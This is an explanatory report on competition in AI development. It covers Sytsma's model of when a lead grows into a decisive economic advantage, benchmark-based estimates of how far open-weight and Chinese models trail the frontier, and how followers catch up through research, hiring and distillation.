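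Mergers could reduce the group to three developers, and it might stay that size. In the table's $64 billion market, four developers break even. With three, each would earn about $7.1 billion before up-front costs, spend $4.2 billion on quality and keep $2.9 billion. A newcomer would bring the number back to four and only break even, so it would have little reason to enter. A further merger would leave two developers keeping more than $12 billion each, but this would be less stable because a third could enter and expect to keep $2.9 billion.

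Cheap substitutes might reduce the group's income more than its size. If free models took three-quarters of a $256 billion market, each developer's spending on quality would fall from $16 billion to $4 billion, but the market would still support four developers as long as the remaining customers valued quality as much. The group would lose its protection if customers stopped paying for better models, because a newcomer could then compete without matching an ever-growing budget. Amodei thinks chatbots are already near that point, since a smarter model does little more for the average user. But he also imagines a pharmaceutical company using a model to work out how to rearrange a molecule, which could be worth tens of millions of dollars.

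## When a lead grows and when it shrinks: a formal model

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models mathematically when a lead in AI fades and when it keeps growing. The model describes two countries or blocs of allied countries, not companies. It assumes that AI can do every job a person can do, so it applies to some later period rather than to the economy of 2026.

In a study for the American research institute RAND, Sytsma calls a lead a "decisive economic advantage" when economic feedback keeps widening it and the follower cannot restore the balance in time to matter. The lead may start small, and the term does not imply that the leader can coerce anyone, unlike Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage".

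### Three gaps that feed one another

The model has three gaps between leader and follower. The technology gap, x, is the difference in how productive each bloc's AI makes a unit of work. The deployment gap, z, is the difference in how much of each economy's work AI does. The hardware gap, h, is the difference in the chips, data centres and power available to run AI. All three are natural logarithms of ratios, so 0 means parity, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means about a hundred times as much.

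At first, outside advantages push all three gaps up. Once this head start has faded, the gaps change at these rates (the Greek letters have different meanings from those in earlier equations):

dx/dt = λx·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = μ·y + λh·h

In the first equation, the term λx is the effect of the current technology gap on its own growth. The coefficient λ is negative if the follower's copying narrows the gap faster than the leader's use of better AI in its own research widens it, and positive if the reverse is true. If λ is −0.14, this term alone would halve the gap in about five years. The second term is learning from use. A bloc that runs more AI collects more data and experience, and β measures how much these improve its technology.

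In the second equation, ρ measures how strongly better technology leads to wider use. The term λz shrinks the deployment gap as the leader runs out of new uses and the follower catches up. The last term, with strength τ, acts as a brake when the leader's advantage in deployment exceeds its advantage in hardware, because the leader then lacks the machines to carry out its plans. The first equation uses the smaller of z and h because a bloc learns only from AI that it runs.

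In the third equation, a richer bloc buys more hardware. The income gap is y, μ is the strength of its effect on hardware purchases, and the λh term shrinks the hardware gap as the follower builds its own capacity. If capital adjusts quickly, y equals x + z, or x + h when hardware is scarce. If capital adjusts slowly, 70% of a productivity gap shows up in income at once, and the rest follows over years as the leader adds buildings and equipment.

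"Scarce" has a narrow meaning here. Hardware is scarce whenever z is larger than h, however many chips the two blocs have.

### Three conditions for a growing lead

In the simplest case, a lead grows because λx is above zero. The technology gap then widens through recursive self-improvement at the scale of a country, even without any contribution from deployment or hardware.

A lead can also grow when λx is negative, through what Sytsma calls a development flywheel. Suppose hardware is ample. The technology gap grows only if learning from use outweighs copying, so βz must exceed −λx·x. The deployment gap grows only if ρx exceeds −λz·z. The ratio z/x therefore has to be above −λx/β and below −ρ/λz. Such a ratio exists only if

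βρ > λxλz

The left side measures the strength of the loop between use and improvement, and the right side that of the two forces that erode a lead.

When hardware is scarce, learning depends on h, and the hardware equation becomes dh/dt = μx + (λh + μ)h. The same reasoning applies, with μ in place of ρ and λh + μ in place of λz:

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

In this third case, the leader spends its extra income on hardware, runs more AI, learns from it and earns still more. A hardware shortage slows the leader but can also protect it, because the poorer follower cannot afford to build as fast. Slow capital accumulation delays this process but does not prevent it.

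None of the conditions depends on the size of the initial lead. Even a 1% lead eventually becomes enormous if any of them holds, while a sevenfold lead fades away if none does.

### The same head start, different outcomes

Sytsma gives several illustrative cases, each with the same six-month head start. In the "stable gap" case, λx, λz and λh are all −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With ample hardware, the lead grows because βρ (0.08) is greater than λxλz (0.0225). With scarce hardware, the lead stays bounded because βμ (0.010) is less than λx(λh + μ) (0.015). Hardware does become scarce in this case, because better technology raises the leader's planned deployment much faster than higher income raises its hardware.

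In the "scaling wall" case, all three λs are −0.25 and the feedback is very weak. In the flywheel case, the λs are −0.2, so leads erode faster than in the stable gap case, but β and ρ are both 0.9 and μ is 0.1. Solving the equations with fast capital also gives how fast each lead eventually grows or fades.

| Case | Ample hardware | Result | Scarce hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 < 0.0625 | Halves every 4 years | 0.0005 < 0.06 | Halves every 3 years |
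| Stable gap | 0.08 > 0.0225 | Doubles every 5 years | 0.010 < 0.015 | Halves every 32 years |
| Flywheel | 0.81 > 0.04 | Doubles every year | 0.09 > 0.02 | Doubles every 4.5 years |

These are doublings of a logarithm, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold and then sixteenfold.

The stable gap does fade, but too slowly to notice over Sytsma's 20-year horizon. It is also close to the line between shrinking and growing. If β and μ were each a fifth higher, βμ would be 0.0144, above the threshold of 0.0135, and the lead would grow, although it would take almost two centuries to double. A government would have trouble telling the two cases apart, because after 20 years the fading lead would still be about 65% of its original size and the growing one would be 8% larger.

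### Four thousand runs

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma simulated 4,000 combinations, drawing each number at random from a range with every value equally likely. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital adjusted quickly in half the runs and slowly in the rest. Sytsma paid special attention to runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the two start with equal incomes, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points faster every year to reach that ratio.

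| Head start | Capital | Lead fades | Lead grows but stays below 100 times | Lead reaches 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |

A longer head start makes extreme gaps more common but barely changes how often leads fade, as the conditions imply.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942, or 96%, had a positive λx. Another 80 reached it through hardware reinvestment and only two through the flywheel alone, because growing deployment usually runs into the hardware limit. In a shorter article with the same title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median time to the gap of about 10 years for runs with a positive λx and 14.5 years for the others, with the fastest run taking three years.

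In the runs where the lead grew but stayed below 100-fold, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. These runs meet the mathematical condition for a decisive economic advantage but hardly fit the verbal definition, since a follower with three-quarters of the leader's income still has many ways to respond.

### How much the ranges decide

Sytsma drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of the draws were positive. The lead grows whenever λx is positive, whatever values the other parameters take within their ranges, so at most 37.5% of the runs could have converged.

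About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of those (78%) reached a hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 runs with a negative λx, 82 (about 5%) did. These separate rates are more informative than the overall figure of 51%, which combines the two groups in proportions that Sytsma chose.

The upper limit of 0.50 is shaky. Sytsma starts from Eth and Davidson's estimate of how much automated research would speed up software, then assumes that half of this progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. The result is an extra growth rate of about 0.5 a year for the leader's technology. But λx is growth per unit of the existing gap. A leader that starts 10% ahead would be about 160 times ahead after ten years with a constant extra growth rate of 0.5, but about 1.4 million times ahead with a λx of 0.5.

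The lower limit may also understate the speed of copying. At −0.30, a technology gap takes more than two years to halve. Sytsma based this rate on how quickly research loses value in ordinary industries. In the illustrative numbers of *Agreements Have a Clock*, diffusion closes almost 11% of the gap every month, and a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress that way. Diffusion at that speed would by itself put λx at about −1.3. In the stable gap case with ample hardware, λxλz would then be 0.19 instead of 0.0225, and the lead would fade. The 11% rate is fitted to a scenario and not measured, but AI developers do seem to copy one another within months. Whole economies may well copy more slowly.

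Sytsma had no data for β and ρ and used the full range from 0 to 1 for each. Their product averages 0.25, while the product λxλz is at most 0.108 when λx and λz are both negative. So even among draws with a negative λx, about 86% meet the flywheel condition, and most of the runs that converge do so only because hardware becomes scarce.

The shares therefore reflect the chosen ranges and are not probabilities. Sytsma warns against reading them as forecasts, but the shorter article also says that "decisive dynamics do not require exceptional assumptions". The simulations cannot establish this, because nobody knows whether a β of 0.5 or a λx of 0.25 is exceptional.

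The equations also put no upper limit on the size of a lead. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, some leads that grow forever in the model would instead level off at a large size.

### Acting early and acting late

Sytsma then tested what a follower could do in the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. The follower waits until the leader is five times as rich and then adopts one of two policies. "Full-stack denial" represents cutting the leader off from chips and infrastructure, and it lowers λx, λh, β and μ and strengthens the hardware brake. "Ecosystem containment" represents keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, and it lowers ρ, β and λz. The table shows how often each policy kept the gap below a hundredfold.

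| Policy | Strength | λx above zero | λx below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 1% | 19% |

In the runs with self-improving AI (a positive λx), strong denial worked about 25% of the time when the follower acted earlier, twice as often as at a fivefold gap. Sytsma concludes that the timing of a policy matters more than its strength. The results support this for self-improving AI, but less clearly for the other runs. In those runs, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, and at a fivefold gap it worked three times as often as weak denial.

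Another reason the policies do poorly against self-improving AI is that their effects are small. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, so it can make λx negative only in runs where λx starts below 0.06, and starting values range up to 0.50. A policy that cut λx by 0.3 would presumably do much better, if one exists. Denial also requires the poorer bloc to control something the richer one needs, such as ASML's lithography machines.

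### What one would have to measure

The gaps are easier to observe than the feedback between them. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares countries by investment, performance and adoption, which roughly correspond to h, x and z.

A widening income gap would not show that any of the three conditions holds. In *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, poor countries automate along the same path as rich ones but ten years later. After 25 years, their average income is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. The model has no feedback loop, and the poor countries eventually get the same boost to growth.

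Estimating λx requires knowing how fast a technology gap closes when neither side gains from wider use, and whether that speed changes as AI takes over more of the leader's research. λx is the most valuable number to estimate because the simulated results depend on it most.

Search engines offer a rough comparison for β. The experiment in *How Important are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* kept a small search engine's algorithm fixed and varied the amount of data it used. More data on rare queries, which made up 74% of traffic, improved the results. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) studied Microsoft's search logs and concluded that sharing Google's search and click data with Microsoft might do little to change market shares. These findings can both be true, since the first is about β and the second is closer to the product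 βρ, because better results matter to the flywheel only if they bring in more use.

Adoption data provide only limited evidence about ρ. Anthropic (2025) found that AI use per person rises strongly with national income. Use was 4.6 times as high as expected from population in Singapore and 2.9 times as high in Canada. But people in different countries can use the same models, so these differences probably reflect wealth more than the quality of the technology. This suggests that higher income directly increases deployment, a link that Sytsma's second equation leaves out. Adding it would give leads another way to grow.

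To estimate μ, one would measure the share of a country's extra income that goes into AI hardware. Sytsma's range runs from roughly current spending to a wartime effort of 10% of GDP. In the stable gap case with scarce hardware, the lead starts to grow once μ passes 0.064, which Sytsma converts to spending 6.4% of GDP instead of 5%.

### Firms that buy from one another

Sytsma's two blocs do not trade, though capital may flow between them, whereas AI developers can buy chips from the same suppliers and pay for access to one another's models. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) sketches the case of a country that imports its AI, where the quality of the AI it uses closes part of the gap with the world frontier each year. In Sytsma's terms, this makes λx more negative, but it does not enable the country to build the next model.

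In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson argues that if countries trade freely, growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc, so a country with 25% of world output could not outgrow the other 75%. It would first need more than half of world output. Davidson also expects trade to spread technology. For example, American AI might direct German workers in German factories, which would leave the new machines in Germany. To stop this, the American government would have to block sales that its own competing companies wanted to make. One reader objected that ideas leak at an ordinary human pace, so a country progressing at 100 times the normal speed would still pull away.

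The hardware reinvestment loop is probably weaker between firms than between countries. A follower need not buy its chips out of current income, because investors can lend against future profits, as they have done for OpenAI and Anthropic. If investors came to believe that only the leader would earn those profits, the loop would become stronger.

The flywheel also works differently when customers can switch. *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) models two firms whose products improve with use. The firm that wins the customers in one period keeps winning them, but it isn't always the firm that started with more data. An entrant whose product will eventually be better can overtake by first pricing below cost to attract customers, an option the follower in Sytsma's model doesn't have. Hagiu and Wright also assume that learning from customers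 eventually stops, whereas in Sytsma's model the effect of β continues indefinitely.

Sytsma holds every number fixed within a run, apart from the follower's late change of policy. *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (Budd, Harris and Vickers, 1993) instead lets both firms choose their effort, and finds that competition tends to move toward the position where their combined payoff is highest. If a monopolist would earn more than two close rivals together, the leader has more to gain from extra effort than the follower does, and the gap tends to widen. The cost of effort can reverse this, so that the follower works harder and catches up.

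A single company would also find it much harder than a country to turn a lead in AI into a dominant share of the world's income, because it owns few factories. Davidson calculates that a company with $1 trillion of physical capital would have to double it every month for nine months to exceed the roughly $400 trillion owned by everyone else. Davidson considers this unlikely but possible. But it is easier for a company than for a country to refuse to sell anything that would help its rivals catch up.

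## How far followers trail the leaders

In Sytsma's model, whether a gap closes matters more than its initial size. Researchers can estimate both for released AI models from test scores. Most estimates from 2025 and 2026 compare the best open-weight model with the best closed one. They also roughly compare China with the United States, since the strongest open-weight models were mostly Chinese.

### Three months, then four

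In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. For each score on its capabilities index (ECI), it measured the time between the first closed model to reach that score and the first open one. The lag varied a lot. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4 came out, but in mid-2024 Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model for a few weeks.

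The average gap of four months that Epoch AI published in May 2026 covers only the first five months of that year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as "widening slightly" since October. The evidence for that is thin, because four months is well inside the earlier interval and Epoch AI had changed its method. For each day, the new method calculates how long it had been since the best closed model was no better than that day's best open model.

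The average gap rose from 7 points to 8, but the two figures are on different versions of the scale, because Epoch AI recalculates all the scores as new test results arrive. OpenAI's o3 scored about 144 in the October data and 147 in the May data, while GPT-5 is fixed at 150. In October, Epoch AI likened the 7-point gap to the difference between o3 and GPT-5. By May that difference was less than 3 points.

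### Why eight points came to four months

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the frontier had been rising by about 14 ECI points a year. At that pace, a gap of 8 points should mean a lag of almost seven months, but Epoch AI measured a lag of four months.

Most of the difference comes from what counts as catching up. Epoch AI resamples the test results many times and treats an open model as level with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. An open model that is probably somewhat worse can therefore count as having caught up. If an open model must score strictly higher, the average lag is six months.

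Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. The frontier had passed that level five months earlier, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. But the margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, so under the lenient rule it could well count as equal to Gemini 3 Pro, and perhaps to later models too, which would shorten its lag.

The remaining month is within the margin of error. The 90% interval for the gap runs from 7 to 11 points, and at 14 points a year, a 7-point gap equals a six-month lag. Big closed releases also matter, because each one widens the gap in points immediately, while the lag grows only day by day.

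An 8-point gap therefore fits a lag of six to seven months. The four-month figure is closer to a lower bound, since it is the age of the newest closed model that the best open model might plausibly equal.

### One model with lags from three months to seven

Several groups tested GLM-5.2, an open model that Zhipu (now also called Z.ai) released on 16 June 2026. Their results for the same model show how much the choice of test matters.

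*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute, tested the hacking skills of the open-weight model GLM-5.2. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. It was also tested on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. There it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

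The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran broader tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking, but that its overall capability was only similar to that of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Cloutier and colleagues describe a similar result from SemiAnalysis' tests of AI agents, which placed GLM-5.2 just ahead of GPT-5.2.

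The Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives the shortest lag. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, uses it to match each leading open model with the first closed model that scored as high. The match for GLM-5.2 was GPT-5.4, from March 2026.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
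| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall capability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| SemiAnalysis, agent tasks | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than in general, so hacking does not always have the longest lag. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, 6–7 months behind on a cybersecurity version of the ECI. Another entry gives a lag of about seven months for reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Both lags are longer than Epoch AI's four-month average but close to the six months its stricter rule gives.

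CAISI's results also suggest that developers tune their models to well-known tests. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. CAISI also wrote a private test, PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on it, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 78.0% for GPT-5.5. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, had rated it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

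Tuning is probably not the whole explanation, because public tests like GPQA Diamond have also become too easy to separate good models. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were about twice as far behind on private tests as on public ones, but it warns that some companies that host open models for testers may run them badly. It adds that OpenAI had some access to FrontierMath, a mathematics test that is supposed to be private. Both problems would make open models look further behind on private tests than they are.

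### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release its weights on 27 July. Nathan Lambert estimated in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that the model had cut the gap with the leaders from 6–9 months, a disputed figure, to perhaps 3–5 months. Kimi K3 ranked third on the Intelligence Index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and first on a web design leaderboard.

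scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated Kimi K3's lag on two scales and got very different results. On the Intelligence Index it was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier. On the ECI, where its preliminary score was 155.5, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and Kimi K3 was very good at those. On FrontierMath it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

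The tests Moonshot chose also favoured Kimi K3. It published results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. The benchmarks included little serious mathematics and no tests of hacking, biology or work with very long documents.

In May 2026, Dario Amodei said China was still six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, Axios reported. Kimi K3 came out ten weeks later. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it lagged far behind in joint hacking tests by AISI and CAISI, although its rankings had seemed to contradict Amodei. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The American models gained full control of the target in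 20 of 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

The two institutes had turned off the American models' system-level safeguards, so the comparison measures Kimi K3 against those models' capabilities rather than what ordinary customers can get from them. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 is weak at hacking because it learned from Claude's answers, which contain little hacking material.

Kimi K3 was also less reliable than the American models. In the simulated network attack it reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest closed model finished six or seven times out of ten. Kimi K3 had therefore caught up on this test if only the best attempt counts, but not for someone who needs an agent to finish the job most of the time. Everyday use may show a similar difference. Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis write that Kimi K3 may outscore Claude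 Fable 5 on their own tests, but they still prefer Fable for daily work.

### Six weeks in the life of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came even closer to the frontier and held a short lead over some closed models. It scored 55 on the Intelligence Index when Moonshot began selling access to it on 23 October 2026, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each had 53, and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, had 58. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) adds that the model also passed Meta's new Muse Wonder.

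By 4 December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had released new models in November. A comparison made just after a big release favors whichever side, open or closed, released the model.

*Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a 6-point gap on the index on 30 April 2026, and Mozilla reports a 3-point gap on 1 September. But points from different months are only roughly comparable, since the leader's score fell from 60 in April to 58 in October even though models had improved, presumably because Artificial Analysis had made the index harder. On the ECI, Mozilla found a gap of 5 points on 1 September, down from an average of 8 earlier in the year.

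The lag Raschka gives for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December is 93 days, compared with 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. These lags imply that the closed models that first reached the two models' scores came out on 1 September and on 9 June, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. American open-weight models therefore trailed Chinese ones by almost three months, while American closed models remained ahead of both.

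### Which date to count from

Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve days before it released the weights. Raschka counted a lag of 64 days up to the release of the weights, but counting up to the opening of the service would make it 52. The release of the weights matters to someone who wants to run the model privately, while the opening of the service is the relevant date for judging what Moonshot can build. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai also announced GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights, which it held back to finish safety work.

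Closed developers can wait much longer before releasing a model. Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, but the company did not release the related Fable 5 until June. Counting from February would add more than three months to the lag of any open model that matched Fable 5. Counting from the end of training for both models would add less, because followers also need time between training and release.

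All these lags are measured backward, from an open model to the closed model it has matched. A forward-looking lag is the time followers will need to match the newest leader, and it can be much longer after a jump in the leader's capabilities. scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on the ECI and projects that Chinese models will reach that score around March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Kimi K3's backward-looking lag on the same scale was about five months.

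### Who has led since early 2025

The leading developers have been much closer to one another. In the first weeks of 2025, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet were within 2 ECI points of each other. The table shows which developer had the highest-scoring released model from then on. It uses Epoch AI's data up to May 2026, scaling01's release dates for June and July, and Epoch AI's later reports for the rest.

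| Lead began | Developer and models | Highest ECI | Time in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI (o3) | 147.3 | 12 weeks |
| 9 July 2025 | xAI (Grok 4) | 147.4 | 4 weeks |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI (GPT-5) | 150.0 | 15 weeks |
| 18 November 2025 | Google DeepMind (Gemini 3 Pro) | 153.5 | 3 weeks |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI (GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex) | 155.9 | 10 weeks |
| 19 February 2026 | Google DeepMind (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 156.6 | 2 weeks |
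| 5 March 2026 | OpenAI (GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro) | 159.4 | 14 weeks |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic (Claude Fable 5) | 160 | 4 weeks |
| 9 July 2026 | OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra) | 169 | 18 weeks |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2) | 174 | Roughly tied by 17 November |

The lead changed hands nine times in 19 months, and no company kept it for more than about four months at a time. But OpenAI held it for roughly four-fifths of the period up to November 2026. Its share would be a little lower if Claude Fable 5.1, which scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, led for some weeks before GPT-6 Astra came out. The frequent changes that David Sacks welcomed were mostly short interruptions of OpenAI's lead.

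Many of the changes are also too small to mean much. Grok 4 overtook o3 by less than 0.2 points, while each model's margin of error spans about 10 points. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 was a clearer jump. It beat the previous record by 5 points, or about four months of progress at the usual pace. But on 17 November, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

A developer can also fall well behind and catch up again. In July 2026, about five months after Gemini 3.1 Pro took the lead, Lambert wrote a ranking in Interconnects that placed Google DeepMind seventh, below Moonshot, xAI, Zhipu and Meta. By October, Gemini 4 Argon was level with GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index.

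### Whether the gap is narrowing

The tests differ so much that only repeated measurements with a similar method can show a trend. Five such measurements are available for open and closed models.

| Measurement | Earlier lag | Later lag |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | 9.8 months, December 2024 | 3.4 months, June 2026 |
| SemiAnalysis' tests (Cloutier and colleagues) | 8.5 months, May 2025 | 4.8 and 6 months, April and June 2026 |
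| Hacking (AISI) | 6–10 months, most of 2025 | 4–7 months, mid-2026 |
| ECI (Epoch AI) | 3.5 months, 2023 to October 2025 | 4 months, January to May 2026 |
| 17 benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | About 4 months, January 2025 | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones, 2026 |

The first three series show the gap narrowing and the last two show it widening, partly because they start at different points. DeepSeek-V3 was almost ten months behind in December 2024. A few weeks later DeepSeek released R1, which on several tests was about four months behind OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview. A series that starts with V3 is therefore likely to show the gap narrowing, and one that starts with R1 to show it widening.

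Cloutier and colleagues claim that open models take half as long to catch up with closed ones in each new era of AI. They divide the history into three eras, use different tests for each, and measure how long open models took to match the era's first important closed model. In the latest era, Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months, a little over half the previous era's 8.5. But GPT-5.2 came out only weeks after Opus 4.5 and scored higher, and open models took six months to match it, so by that measure the time fell by less than a third. Three eras are also too few to establish a regular pattern.

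Even the 8.5-month figure is disputable. The count ends in May 2025, when an updated R1 passed o1-preview on SemiAnalysis' tests. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that, on other tasks, open models still had not caught up with the o1 generation after 11 months.

AISI provides better evidence of narrowing because it chose its 70 short tasks to compare new models with old ones. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) also found that the general gap had narrowed over two years, to between four and eight months. But in April 2026 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and GLM-5.2 had only matched models from before those jumps. Kimi K3's low score on ExploitBench and Epoch AI's estimate that GLM-5.3 trails by 6–7 months suggest that the gap in hacking did not keep shrinking.

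User preferences have swung similarly. The investor Tunguz compared open and closed models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' answers. Closed models led by a wide margin in 2023, open models nearly matched them for almost a year after R1, and closed models then pulled ahead again with GPT-5.2 and Claude Fable 5.

Overall, the measurements show no lasting narrowing or widening of the gap since early 2025. The best open models have usually trailed the leaders by three to seven months, and by more on private tests. Projections from these data disagree. Mozilla calculates that the length of task a model can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates continued, open models would catch up on this measure in about eleven months. In scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models overtake American ones on the Intelligence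 Index in late 2027 but never do on the ECI.

A steady lag means no developer's released models had left the others behind by December 2026, but the gap in points can still widen if the leading models improve faster. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated that Anthropic alone was improving by 25 ECI points a year if Mythos Preview is included. At that pace, a six-month lag would equal more than 12 points instead of 7.

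## How followers catch up, and whether they can be stopped

Followers have stayed roughly the same distance behind the frontier since early 2025 while using far less compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. Followers make up part of this difference by using what other developers have already learned. They read published research, hire people who know unpublished methods, and train their models on the outputs of leading models.

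tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, split Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which rests on domestic chips, researchers and data, and a part derived from the United States. The American part includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, returning researchers and espionage. American developers and their government can try to cut that part off, but they have little hold over the rest.

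### Papers, people and stolen secrets

Followers can quickly adopt published ideas. The late-2024 paper Gated Delta Networks described a design that lets a model handle long texts more efficiently. By mid-2026 Moonshot had built a related design into Kimi K3, and Alibaba had adopted a similar one, according to Interconnects. Moonshot says this and other changes made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning compute into capability. But leading developers read the same papers, so Epoch AI doubts that shared research does much to offset a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

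Followers can also learn from a method that nobody has published, because a new product proves that the method exists. OpenAI did not publish how o1, its first reasoning model, worked, yet several developers built reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months. According to Cloutier and colleagues, in each era of language models one developer jumps ahead, and the others work out what it did and copy it. Epoch AI estimates that even a follower that understood the method on release day would need perhaps three months to train a new model.

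Researchers who change employers take with them details that papers leave out. Mistral's founders came from Meta and Google DeepMind, and former OpenAI staff founded Thinking Machines. But researchers also move from followers to leaders, and the richest companies can outbid the rest. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Staff movement therefore probably helps American developers keep up with one another more than it helps Chinese developers.

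Stealing a model's weights would give a follower the whole model at once. It is hard to judge how much theft has helped followers catch up, because thieves and victims both have reasons to keep quiet. The main public accusations of 2026 are about copying models' answers rather than their weights.

### How distillation works

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. In the original, technical form of distillation, a "student" model learns to reproduce all of a "teacher" model's probabilities. If the teacher gives token *v* the probability p(*v*) and the student gives it q(*v*), training reduces

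−Σ p(*v*) log q(*v*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A customer of a closed model sees only the token *y* that the teacher chose, so the student can only reduce −log q(*y*). Suppose the teacher gives "big" a 60% chance and "large" 35%. The first method teaches the student both numbers at once. With only finished text, the student needs many examples to learn that "large" was nearly as good.

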